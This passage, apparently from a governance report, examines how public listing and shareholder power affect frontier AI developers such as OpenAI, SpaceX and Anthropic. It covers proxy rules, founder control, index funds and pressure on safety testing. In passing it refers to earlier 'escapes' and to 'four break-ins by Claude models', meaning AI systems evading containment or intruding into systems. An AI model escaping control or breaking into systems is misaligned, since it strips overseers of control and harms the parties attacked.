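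Other evidence suggests that the Foundation's oversight is limited. Not For Private Gain could find no Foundation staff assigned to overseeing the company, and by September the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack. Part-time directors who rely on the company for information can delay a release when shown a problem, but will struggle to find problems the company has missed.

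On the pessimistic reading, the Foundation's wealth could discourage it from halting a model. At the end of 2025, it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing reported by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Its grants that year came to about $41 million. A 10% fall in the value of its stock would cost it $14 billion, roughly 340 times as much. If halting a model caused such a fall, the Foundation would lose money it had meant for medical research.

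The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years of the restructuring. That implies a company worth more than $5 trillion and growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias the safety committee toward speed.

The Foundation has had this financial interest in OpenAI since October 2025, and private valuations already move its wealth by tens of billions of dollars. A listing would make the company's value change every few seconds instead of a few times a year, when it raises money. Directors would see any fall in the share price after a safety decision the same day.

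Going public would also make it much easier for the Foundation to sell its stock. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, and to do that it would have to sell more than a sixth of the stock it held at the end of 2025. Because its control depends on its Class N shares, it could sell nearly all its ordinary shares over a decade and still appoint the board. It would then have far less reason to care about the share price, though its warrant would still reward growth unless it sold or gave that up too. Selling the ordinary shares would weaken its protection against shareholders who wanted to remove its directors.

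This would work only if the new charter left Class N unchanged. Listed companies' charters often end special voting rights when the holder's stake falls below a set percentage, and investors usually like such terms. At OpenAI, such a clause would force the Foundation to either keep its financial stake in the share price or lose control of the company. Adding the clause would require the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California, and the clause would first become public in the S-1.

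## What can public shareholders make a listed AI developer do?

Public shareholders have little power to force a listed company to act. Under Delaware and Texas law the directors run the business, so shareholders cannot vote to withdraw a model or cancel a data centre, and most of the resolutions they pass are only advisory. At SpaceX and Anthropic, the founders can also win any general vote. Shareholders still have several tools, but founder control weakens some much more than others.

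| Tool | At SpaceX | At Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting on directors | Musk decides every seat | The founders decide three seats and the Trust four |
| Shareholder proposals | Filers need $1 million of stock, and Musk can defeat them | Filers need as little as $2,000 of stock, and the founders can defeat them unless they split |
| Public letters and vote-no campaigns | Can embarrass Musk but not outvote him | The same, and the Trust's directors never face a public vote |
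| Demands to see company records | Open to holders of six months' standing | Open to any holder |
| Selling, or refusing to buy | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### Protest votes

Shareholders rarely vote directors out. Average support for directors in 2026 was 95.4% across the Russell 3000, an index of most large and mid-sized US companies, and 92.9% at recently listed ones, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*. At many companies, a director who wins less than half of the votes must offer to resign.

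A founder's votes remove that danger. John Elkann, a Meta director who attended about 70% of his meetings in 2025, won re-election in 2026 with 82.7% of the vote. In *Meta AGM Results*, the blogger Mr. CorpGov estimated that Elkann's support was 44.6% without Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

Companies must publish vote totals within four business days, but they don't have to split them by share class, so analysts must estimate how outsiders voted. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reported that shareholders at seven companies proposed that results be reported by class in 2026. At Anthropic, outsiders could largely work out how they voted as a group, because the founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote.

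A vote-no campaign urges shareholders to oppose particular directors. Before Amazon's shareholder meeting in May 2026, investors campaigned against Patricia Stonesifer because she sat on the committee they blamed for keeping shareholder proposals off the ballot (PRI hosts their case at *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*). Public shareholders could not use this tactic over safety at Anthropic, because the Trust chose both members of the safety and risk committee and public shareholders never vote on them.

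### The federal rule on proposals

Since 1942, the SEC's Rule 14a-8 has made companies print qualifying shareholders' proposals in the proxy statement, which goes to every voter before the annual meeting. Filing a proposal therefore costs a shareholder almost nothing. A shareholder qualifies by holding $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one, and cannot pool stock with others to reach these amounts.

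Companies may leave out shareholder proposals that deal with ordinary business or that state law does not let shareholders pass. A resolution ordering Anthropic to hold back a model would probably fail on both grounds, so shareholders usually ask for a report or a new board procedure instead.

Nearly everyone who bought in the recent IPOs has yet to meet the holding period for filing a proposal. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic stock on its first day of trading can't file one until 19 November 2027, so it would probably have to wait for the 2028 meeting. Staff and early investors who already held voting shares may qualify sooner.

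The rule may not last that long. Companies used to ask SEC staff to confirm that they could leave out a shareholder's proposal. Keel, May and colleagues explain in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and the rest in August 2026. A company must still file its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, but a shareholder who disagrees now has to sue. Six did so in the 2026 proxy season.

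SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the change "did not create the chaos that many feared," according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Amazon's record is less reassuring. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed with it on five, filers withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and shareholders voted on none of them, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

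In September, the SEC (2026) proposed repealing the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. The shareholder activist McRitchie (2026) writes in *Lobby Day* that comments closed on 20 November and that the SEC could hold a final vote before the 2027 season of annual meetings. The SEC expects repeal to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but does not estimate the dollar value of the rule's benefits.

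McRitchie, who opposes repeal, cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% gain in the share price beyond what market movements explain. That evidence is relevant to proposals about voting rights but has little bearing on requests for AI reports, which do not pass.

Repeal would leave proposals to state law and company bylaws. No US state requires companies to publish them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Shareholders could still raise a matter at the meeting, or pay to solicit votes themselves. But the SEC also wants to let managers cast other shareholders' votes on proposals that are missing from the company's ballot card, unless those shareholders tick a box to prevent it. At a founder-controlled company, this would reduce a proposal's recorded support, which is usually all a filer can hope for,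 without changing who wins.

In a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC does (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). The NLPC has made the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*).

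### Texas's higher bar

SpaceX has opted into Texas's own limits on proposals, as *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* noted. A 2025 state law lets listed companies with their head office in Texas, or a listing on a Texas exchange, accept a proposal only from a shareholder or group that:

- owns voting stock worth at least $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares;
- holds it for six months before the meeting and until the meeting ends;
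- solicits the holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

A filer has to meet only one of the two ownership tests. At SpaceX, $1 million of stock, or 7,408 shares at the offer price of $135, is therefore enough, while a 3% stake would cost $53 billion.

| Holder | Value at $135 a share | Federal ownership test | Texas ownership test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retired teacher with 20 shares | $2,700 | Passes after three years | Fails |
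| Charity with 1,000 shares | $135,000 | Passes after one year | Fails |
| Eight such charities together | $1.08 million | Each passes alone after one year | Pass after six months |
| Pension fund with 370,000 shares | About $50 million | Passes after one year | Passes after six months |

At an ordinary company, the duty to solicit holders of 67% of the votes would be the most expensive condition, because it means contacting a great many investors. At SpaceX, all shareholders except Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so a filer cannot reach 67% without soliciting him. A letter to him alone would cover about 82%, but a court might not accept that as a real solicitation.

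While Rule 14a-8 remains in force, shareholders who file proposals at SpaceX probably have to meet both the federal and the Texas conditions, because the federal rule lets companies leave out proposals that state law does not allow. If the SEC repeals the rule, shareholders who meet the Texas conditions will have to pay to mail their proposals themselves. Shareholders of Exxon Mobil and Dell approved moves to Texas in 2026, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026), so more large companies will be able to adopt the same limits.

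### Letters, records and selling

Investors who want to persuade other shareholders can publish an open letter. Those who own more than $5 million of the company's stock must file the letter with the SEC, and smaller holders can choose to. Filed letters appear beside the company's own documents. The SEC has proposed abolishing these filings. If it does, investors could still post letters on their own websites, but fewer people would find them.

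Founder control doesn't directly affect shareholders' right to demand records. Any Anthropic shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing on credible evidence, can ask a Delaware court to order the company to hand over formal board papers. For example, a shareholder could ask for the board minutes that discuss the four break-ins by Claude models, to learn whether directors asked any questions. Texas law, which governs SpaceX, requires a shareholder to have owned shares for six months or to hold a 5% stake, and it now excludes most emails and text messages. SpaceX's first public buyers reach six months on 12 December 2026.

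Shareholders can also sell without anyone's permission. *‘Novel and extreme’* (Grice, 2026) reports that the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension refused to buy SpaceX shares because of an excessive price and what it called a "catastrophic governance structure". Selling existing shares doesn't change the company's cash, because the money comes from another investor. Refusing to buy new shares affects the company more, because it raises the cost of its next round of funding. But the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have estimated that the investors who shun companies on ethical grounds are too small a group to change those companies' cost of capital much.

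### Votes on AI at the big technology companies

Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has held an annual meeting as a listed company, so the best evidence comes from Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of proposals rose into double digits over the same period.

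The table shows the main results from each company's latest meeting for which votes are public. The Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which assumes that every founder-class share voted with the board. The Meta estimates come from Mr. CorpGov.

| Company | What filers asked for | All votes | Outside holders only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
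| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Oversight of AI data usage | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on data centres and climate targets | 18.4% | No founder majority |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data usage | 13.4% | No founder majority |
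| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on preventing human rights abuses by customers | 26.3% | No founder majority |

At Microsoft, about 36% of votes had backed a similar NLPC proposal on AI data in December 2024, nearly three times the share a year later. Support has also fallen for proposals unrelated to AI. At Amazon, support for a proposal on plastic packaging fell from 49% in 2022 to 13.5% in 2025, and support for one on warehouse conditions from 44% to 22% (GeekWire, 2025). Across the Russell 3000, proposals voted on in the first half of 2026 received 24% support on average, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). AI proposals therefore do worse than most, even after accounting for the founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta.

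Founder control can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may drop a proposal that won less than 5% the first time shareholders voted on it, less than 15% the second time, or less than 25% after that. These percentages include the founders' votes. At Alphabet, outsiders cast about 32% of the votes in 2026, so a proposal that the founders oppose needs 47% of the outside votes to reach 15% overall. The next table shows the same calculation for SpaceX and Anthropic, assuming that everyone votes and the founders vote no.

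| | Outsiders' share of votes | Outside support needed after first vote | After second vote | After third vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 32% | 16% | 47% | 78% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 12% | 35% | 58% |
| SpaceX | 18% | 28% | 85% | Impossible |

SpaceX could exclude a proposal from the ballot after its third vote even if every shareholder except Musk supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that a proposal on AI data will return, but Alphabet may be able to exclude it in 2027. The proposal won 12.2% on its second vote, below the 15% needed to resubmit it, although more than a third of outside votes backed it.

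### What the companies did

None of the AI proposals passed, and the boards mostly replied that existing policies or reports already covered the subject. The clearest change came at Alphabet, which created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to oppose formal AI oversight by the audit committee. The committee met once in 2025. Shareholder pressure may have contributed to its creation, but Alphabet had plenty of other reasons to want such a committee.

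In September 2025, more than two months before the human rights vote, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reporting by the Guardian and protests by staff. Shareholders vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, is the lead filer, joined by 55 other shareholders. Together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million behind the previous year's proposal, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). If the vote share also grows, Microsoft's board will find it harder to dismiss the request as fringe.

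### Who the shareholders are

Small investors that campaign on social or political issues file most shareholder proposals. At Alphabet in 2026, religious, union-linked and ethical funds filed six of the ten, and conservative groups filed the other four. Both groups raised concerns about AI. A Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked about training data, and its proposal won more support from outside shareholders than any other AI proposal on the ballot.

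Public pension funds have more money and care most about voting rights. Before SpaceX listed, large funds in New York and California called its structure "novel and extreme". More than a dozen state treasurers have also written to the SEC to defend the shareholder proposal rule.

Retail investors hold a growing share of the AI companies. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), or up to 196 million shares worth about $16 billion at the offer price. But individual investors typically vote only about three in ten of their shares, and no organised group of them has yet made specific requests of the AI developers.

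Employees own stock too, and they know more than other shareholders about what happens inside the company. In 2019 more than 8,000 Amazon employees signed a letter backing a staff proposal for a climate plan. The proposal won about 30% of the vote, and Amazon announced its Climate Pledge four months later. The employees also planned a walkout, so the vote probably wasn't the main reason Amazon acted. Anthropic's staff could file a similar proposal on safety, and some of them may be the only people eligible to file one in 2027.

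The largest outside shareholders are index funds, which buy every company in an index and cannot sell a company's shares over how it is run. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street manage most of the money in US index funds. They tend to ask for disclosure and competent boards, more often in private meetings than through shareholder proposals. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, went further in 2023 by publishing its expectations for how boards should oversee AI.

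### The universal-owner argument

Some people hope that index funds will restrain AI developers out of self-interest. James Hawley and Andrew Williams set out the underlying theory in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). A "universal owner," a fund that owns shares across the whole market, bears the damage that one company does to the others because it owns them too. It should therefore want each company to avoid harms that a shareholder in that company alone would ignore.

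Suppose a fund owns 7% of every listed company, including an AI developer worth $1.5 trillion. Delaying a risky model would cut the developer's value by 10%, or $150 billion. Releasing it now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cut the value of the rest of the market, worth $70 trillion, by a quarter, which is an expected loss of $175 billion. An investor who owns shares only in the developer prefers to release the model. The fund would lose $10.5 billion from the delay but avoid an expected loss of $12.25 billion, so it should vote for the delay.

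The argument extends even to human extinction, because a universal owner has reason to care about a risk that would destroy every company, unlike an investor choosing between companies.

But the same fund also owns the companies that profit from AI, including many that Anthropic has committed to pay for computing. If the delay in this example also cost those suppliers $50 billion, the fund would prefer the release. The fund's preference depends on the size of the accident risk, and fund managers have no special knowledge of that risk.

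The fund's manager also doesn't keep the fund's gains. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that index fund managers have weak incentives to supervise companies because their fees are a tiny fraction of the money they manage. In the example, the delay leaves the fund $1.75 billion better off. At a fee of 0.04%, its manager earns an extra $700,000 a year, which is little reason to start a public fight with a trillion-dollar company that might also be a client.

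Such a fight also carries legal risk. In February 2025 SEC staff said that investors who pressure management could lose the right to use a simpler form for reporting large stakes, and BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused meetings with companies. Texas and other states have sued the three big managers, accusing them of using their shares in rival coal companies to reduce output. If index funds pressed every AI developer to slow down together, as the theory recommends, they would invite the same accusation.

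Their voting gives the theory little support. In the 2024 US season, Vanguard backed none of the 400 environmental and social proposals it considered. BlackRock backed about 4% of those it voted on worldwide in the year to June 2024. At Amazon in 2026, the climate proposal got 18.4% of the vote, more than any other AI-related proposal there. The three managers' funds hold roughly a fifth of Amazon's stock, so they cannot all have supported it.

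The large index funds do vote against founders on other matters. Outside support for equal voting rights in 2026 was an estimated 96% at Alphabet and 85% at Meta, which would have been impossible unless most of these funds had voted in favor. They evidently will oppose a board when their own power as shareholders is at stake.

This is only a partial test of the theory, because votes on these proposals are a poor guide to how investors would vote on catastrophic risk. None of the 20 shareholder proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026 concerned AI-enabled weapons, loss of control or the pace of training. A fund could reject a report on water use and still support outside safety tests of dangerous models. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the shareholder filing the proposal has found a clear problem and a sensible remedy. An AI accident that damaged other companies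 in the index would be a clear problem, so votes held after one would test the theory better.

### Do shareholders want caution or growth?

Most public shareholders have voted to leave decisions about AI to managers, while a cautious minority asks for more information. That minority worries mainly about data, misinformation, energy and human rights, and almost never asks a company to build less. After Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion, shareholders who filed proposals responded by requesting reports on the spending's side effects.

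Shareholders who want faster growth have not needed to file proposals, because managers at all four companies already wanted it. They might start filing them if a developer slowed down for safety, but at Anthropic and SpaceX impatient investors could not outvote the founders and would have to sell their shares instead.

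## Does a stock price pull a developer away from its mission?

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sell, and enough selling lowers the share price. A low price does not remove Elon Musk or Anthropic's co-founders from their jobs, but it reduces the value of their staff's shares, makes raising money more expensive and affects what outsiders think of them. It could therefore change their decisions without a shareholder vote.

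Tangermann (2026) went further in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, writing hours before Anthropic's shares began trading that the company would now be beholden to its shareholders first. That is legally wrong, because Anthropic's directors must also weigh the public benefit and its founders win the general vote, but it could still prove right about how the company behaves.

### Pressure that doesn't need votes

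Pay is the most direct way a stock price could pull a developer away from its mission. The IPO was set to make the average Anthropic employee worth more than $40 million and at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Someone with $40 million of stock would lose $4 million if the price fell 10%. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. An average employee who did so would have had about $4 million in cash, before tax, and $36 million still tied to the share price until at least mid-May 2027, if the usual lock-up applies.

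That much money could make employees either less or more willing to object. An engineer with $36 million in unsold stock has a reason to keep quiet about a problem that would delay the next model, while one with $4 million in the bank can afford to resign over it. Anthropic seems to have worried about the first kind of engineer, since it has asked job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero (Fore, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

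Research suggests that companies act differently around the time their executives can sell shares. In *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares became sellable, spending on research and equipment grew more slowly and companies were more likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts. At most companies, executives' shares become sellable in stages, but when a lock-up ends, nearly everyone's do so at about the same time.

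Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder's 240 million shares were worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost the founder about $400 million and the charities receiving the donations about $1.6 billion. The pledge therefore removes most of the founders' selfish reason to want a high share price, but those who believe their donations will save lives still have an unselfish one. Anthropic's public benefit fund also benefits from a high price, since its 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

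Musk has made no such arrangement at SpaceX, and his largest stock awards depend partly on the company's market value, which gives him a stronger interest in the price than Anthropic's founders have. But the awards also require a Mars colony or data centres in space, so he loses little from a bad quarter if he is patient.

The need for capital is harder for a founder to resist, because voting rights don't protect a company that runs out of money. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and Rijo describes those commitments as running over the next two decades. The $131 billion it already had and the money it raised in November add up to roughly $250 billion. Customers or investors will have to supply the rest.

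If Anthropic sold another $50 billion of stock at $83 a share, it would issue about 602 million shares, adding 3.3% to the number it had at the offer valuation. At $40 a share it would issue 1.25 billion, adding 6.9%. The founders' Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote, so a low price would reduce their wealth but not their control. They would lose real freedom only if investors stopped buying altogether and revenue couldn't cover the computing bills. That isn't close to happening. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

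SpaceX is less exposed to a loss of confidence in its AI models, because Starlink's revenue can help pay for xAI.

Companies also use their shares to buy other companies. Paying for Cursor entirely in stock would have taken 444 million SpaceX shares at the IPO price but 889 million at half that price, and a rival with a stronger share price could have outbid SpaceX. An AI developer that wants to buy start-ups or hire away researchers with stock therefore has a reason to keep its share price up. Takeover offers, the main danger of a low share price at an ordinary company, are less of a worry here because neither company can be sold without its founders' agreement.

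By the morning of Anthropic's debut, five analysts had rated the stock a buy, with an average target of about $116. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that some investors' main question was growth. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz used prediction markets to estimate that the slowdown cut Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. He attributed the weak quarter largely to the models, since customers disliked some of Anthropic's releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

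Investors accepted the operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter and still bought the company's shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. They judge a frontier AI developer by its revenue growth, and the surest way to increase revenue is to release a better model than competitors have. A company trying to hit a growth target would be more tempted to shorten a model's safety testing than to cut the safety team's budget.

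### What happens to companies that go public

Companies choose when to list, often just after their best work, so a company might look worse afterwards even if listing did no harm. To address this, Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compares about 1,500 American companies that completed an IPO with about 300 that withdrew theirs. All of them had filed between 1985 and 2003.

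Weak companies might be more likely to cancel their listings, so he also used chance movements in the stock market. When the Nasdaq index falls in the two months after a company files to go public, the company is more likely to cancel, however good its research is. Companies that happened to file before a fall can therefore be used to estimate what the others would have done had they stayed private.

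Listed companies produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but each of their patents received about 40% fewer citations from later patents, a sign of less original work. Their inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, and those who stayed became less productive. The listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms' patents.

Patents are a poor measure of innovation at an AI developer, which keeps its most valuable methods secret. Most of Bernstein's companies were also small, and a trillion-dollar company may react differently to a listing. The departures seem more likely to carry over, since employees who have become rich can leave whenever they like. The acquisitions may too. SpaceX, for example, bought Cursor within about two months of listing.

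Bernstein also found that the drop in quality was smaller where the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. Musk chairs SpaceX's board, and Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. If the drop came mainly from managers who feared for their jobs, it should be mild at both companies.

The best-known evidence on quarterly targets is a survey of 401 financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, published in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Some 55% would delay a new project even if that cost the company some long-term value, and 78% would give up value to make earnings look smoother. The survey recorded what executives said they would do rather than what they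 did, but they probably didn't exaggerate, because the answers are embarrassing.

Safety work resembles maintenance in that skipping it saves money now and the damage may appear years later, or never. The survey applies less well to AI developers in other respects. It was about earnings, which their investors mostly ignore, and a missed target threatens an executive who can be fired more than a founder who can't.

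In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared the actual investment of listed American companies with that of private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested roughly twice as much relative to their assets, and they increased investment much more when their prospects improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if fear of the market's reaction caused it.

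The private companies studied were mostly closely held firms whose owners answered to hardly anyone. Anthropic was different, since it had raised money from dozens of investors before its IPO. Underinvestment is also not the problem at companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

Federal tax returns, which cover a far broader range of companies, suggest the opposite. Naomi Feldman and colleagues used them in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021) and found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, above all in research. Companies also shifted their investment towards research after an IPO and away from it when they went private again.

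*Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017), by Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu, offers a way to reconcile the results. In industries that rely on outside money, listed companies spent more on research and had better patents than private ones, but they had no such advantage in industries that can fund themselves. Frontier AI depends on outside money more than almost any other industry, so on this evidence a listing should increase its research.

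Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, raised a simpler objection in 2018. Critics have accused American companies of short-sightedness since at least the early 1980s. Kaplan argued that if the critics had been right, corporate profits would have suffered by then, but profits were close to record highs.

All of these researchers treat more research and investment as good, but for an AI developer that depends on the research. The company may be studying how to look inside its models, or training a more dangerous one. If Feldman's results apply, public money will speed up both. If Bernstein's apply, the company may do less original work on both and buy more of what it needs. None of the studies separates research that makes a product stronger from research that makes it safer, so they can't show which kind a company would cut back when the two compete for the same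 engineers and chips.

The research therefore supports a narrower worry than critics usually express. Stock markets may rush ambitious companies, and managers whose jobs are at risk feel that pressure most, but markets do not seem to deprive these companies of money.

### Companies that listed with a mission

People usually cite Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, as an example of a company that lost its mission after going public. Etsy had been a certified B Corp since 2012, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. It went public in April 2015 with ordinary shares that carried one vote each.

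B Lab required its certified companies incorporated in Delaware to become public benefit corporations (PBCs), and Etsy had until the end of 2017 to do so. In May of that year, a hedge fund with about 2% of the stock publicly criticized the company's spending. Etsy replaced its chief executive and announced job cuts the same day. More cuts followed in June. In November, Etsy said it would not become a PBC and would let its certification lapse.

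Etsy's shareholders never voted on giving up the certification, because it was a private label that the board could drop on its own. At the time, the law required approval from two-thirds of the shares to become a PBC. Etsy shows that pressure from investors can change a company quickly, but it was vulnerable because it had an ordinary voting structure. A hedge fund with a 2% stake could not do the same at SpaceX or Anthropic.

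Companies that were PBCs when they listed have mostly remained so.

| Company | Went public | Public benefit status since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vital Farms (eggs) | 2020 | Kept, still a PBC in 2025 |
| Lemonade (insurance) | 2020 | Kept, still a PBC in 2025 |
| Coursera (online courses) | 2021 | Kept, still a PBC in 2025 |
| Allbirds (shoes) | 2021 | Asked shareholders in 2026 to let it drop the form |
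| Veeva (software for drug companies) | 2013 | Became a PBC in 2021 with about 99% of the votes cast |

Lemonade remained a public benefit corporation even though its shares lost more than 90% of their value between early 2021 and their low point. But keeping that status was cheap. The company's best-known public benefit, giving leftover premiums to charities that its customers choose, costs about $2 million a year, against revenue of more than $500 million.

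Customers pay Vital Farms extra for eggs from hens kept on pasture, so its mission is also what it sells. Revenue nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, and the company has rarely had to choose between its purpose and its profits.

Allbirds did have to choose between its mission and its share price. It listed with environmental conservation written into its charter, and then its sales and share price collapsed. In spring 2026 it agreed to sell the shoe business, announced that it would rent out AI computing power, and asked its shareholders to remove its public benefit status along with the old business. Since 2020 Delaware has required only a simple majority of the voting power to remove that status, down from two-thirds, so the legal barrier is now low at a company without founder control.

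Investors don't seem to mind when a developer is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that this status could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock, but the company sold its shares at a valuation more than 50% higher than the one private investors had given it in May.

The indifference could mean that investors respect a company's mission or that they don't expect it to cost anything. The second explanation fits the record so far better, because no listed PBC appears to have given up a large part of its revenue for its stated benefit. Holding back a frontier model for a year could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars, and no one can infer from an egg company's record what Anthropic's directors would do when facing a loss of that size.

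Anthropic could not give up its legal form, as Allbirds did, unless its founders and the Trust's directors both agreed. But it could keep that form and quietly interpret it more loosely without a shareholder vote, and a mission is more likely to fade this way at a company worth over a trillion dollars.

### Pressure before the listing

Private companies also have investors. In September 2026, before Anthropic listed, the technology scholar Dave Karpf argued for regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), describing AI companies as in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Dario Amodei agreed with part of this, writing that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

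OpenAI was private when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees were about to sell some of their stock to investors in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Concern about the sale can't have been the only reason almost the whole staff threatened to leave, but the episode shows that stock can influence people long before it trades on an exchange.

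Anthropic also loosened a commitment while it was private, without any influence from public shareholders. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. The company reasoned that pausing alone while its rivals carried on would not make the world safer. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as taking the same position.

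However, Anthropic made some of its most expensive safety choices when it was small and private. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had paid a team to study the inner workings of AI models for about four years before the work had any commercial value. In the same talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and had probably lost business as a result. He was describing his own record, but the published research supports the first claim, and ChatGPT's success makes the second easy to believe.

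Anthropic's founders have more formal control than they did in 2022, when a six-month delay disappointed a handful of investors who had backed the company because of its views on safety. But if the company were listed, a delay of the same length in 2027 would affect thousands of employees with fortunes in stock, millions of shareholders, and suppliers owed hundreds of billions of dollars.

A listing can also free a company from powerful backers. Amazon and Google, which together own close to 30% of Anthropic, are also its suppliers and competitors. Money from millions of public investors comes with fewer conditions, because no single investor can withhold the next round of funding. This effect is limited for Anthropic, because its suppliers now hold much of their influence through contracts instead of shares. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone was $121.3 billion in the amended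 filing, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier.

Amodei's best argument is that a reputation for caution is worth money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published after the IPO, he wrote that many recruits joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that rivals tend to copy such a practice once they hear it has lost them candidates. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers. This is plausible for banks and hospitals, which have to trust a supplier with their data.

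But safety work helps a company's reputation only if people hear about it, and the people best placed to judge Anthropic have become less friendly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies who had helped to create it. Days before the debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the debut more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters.

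### The first test

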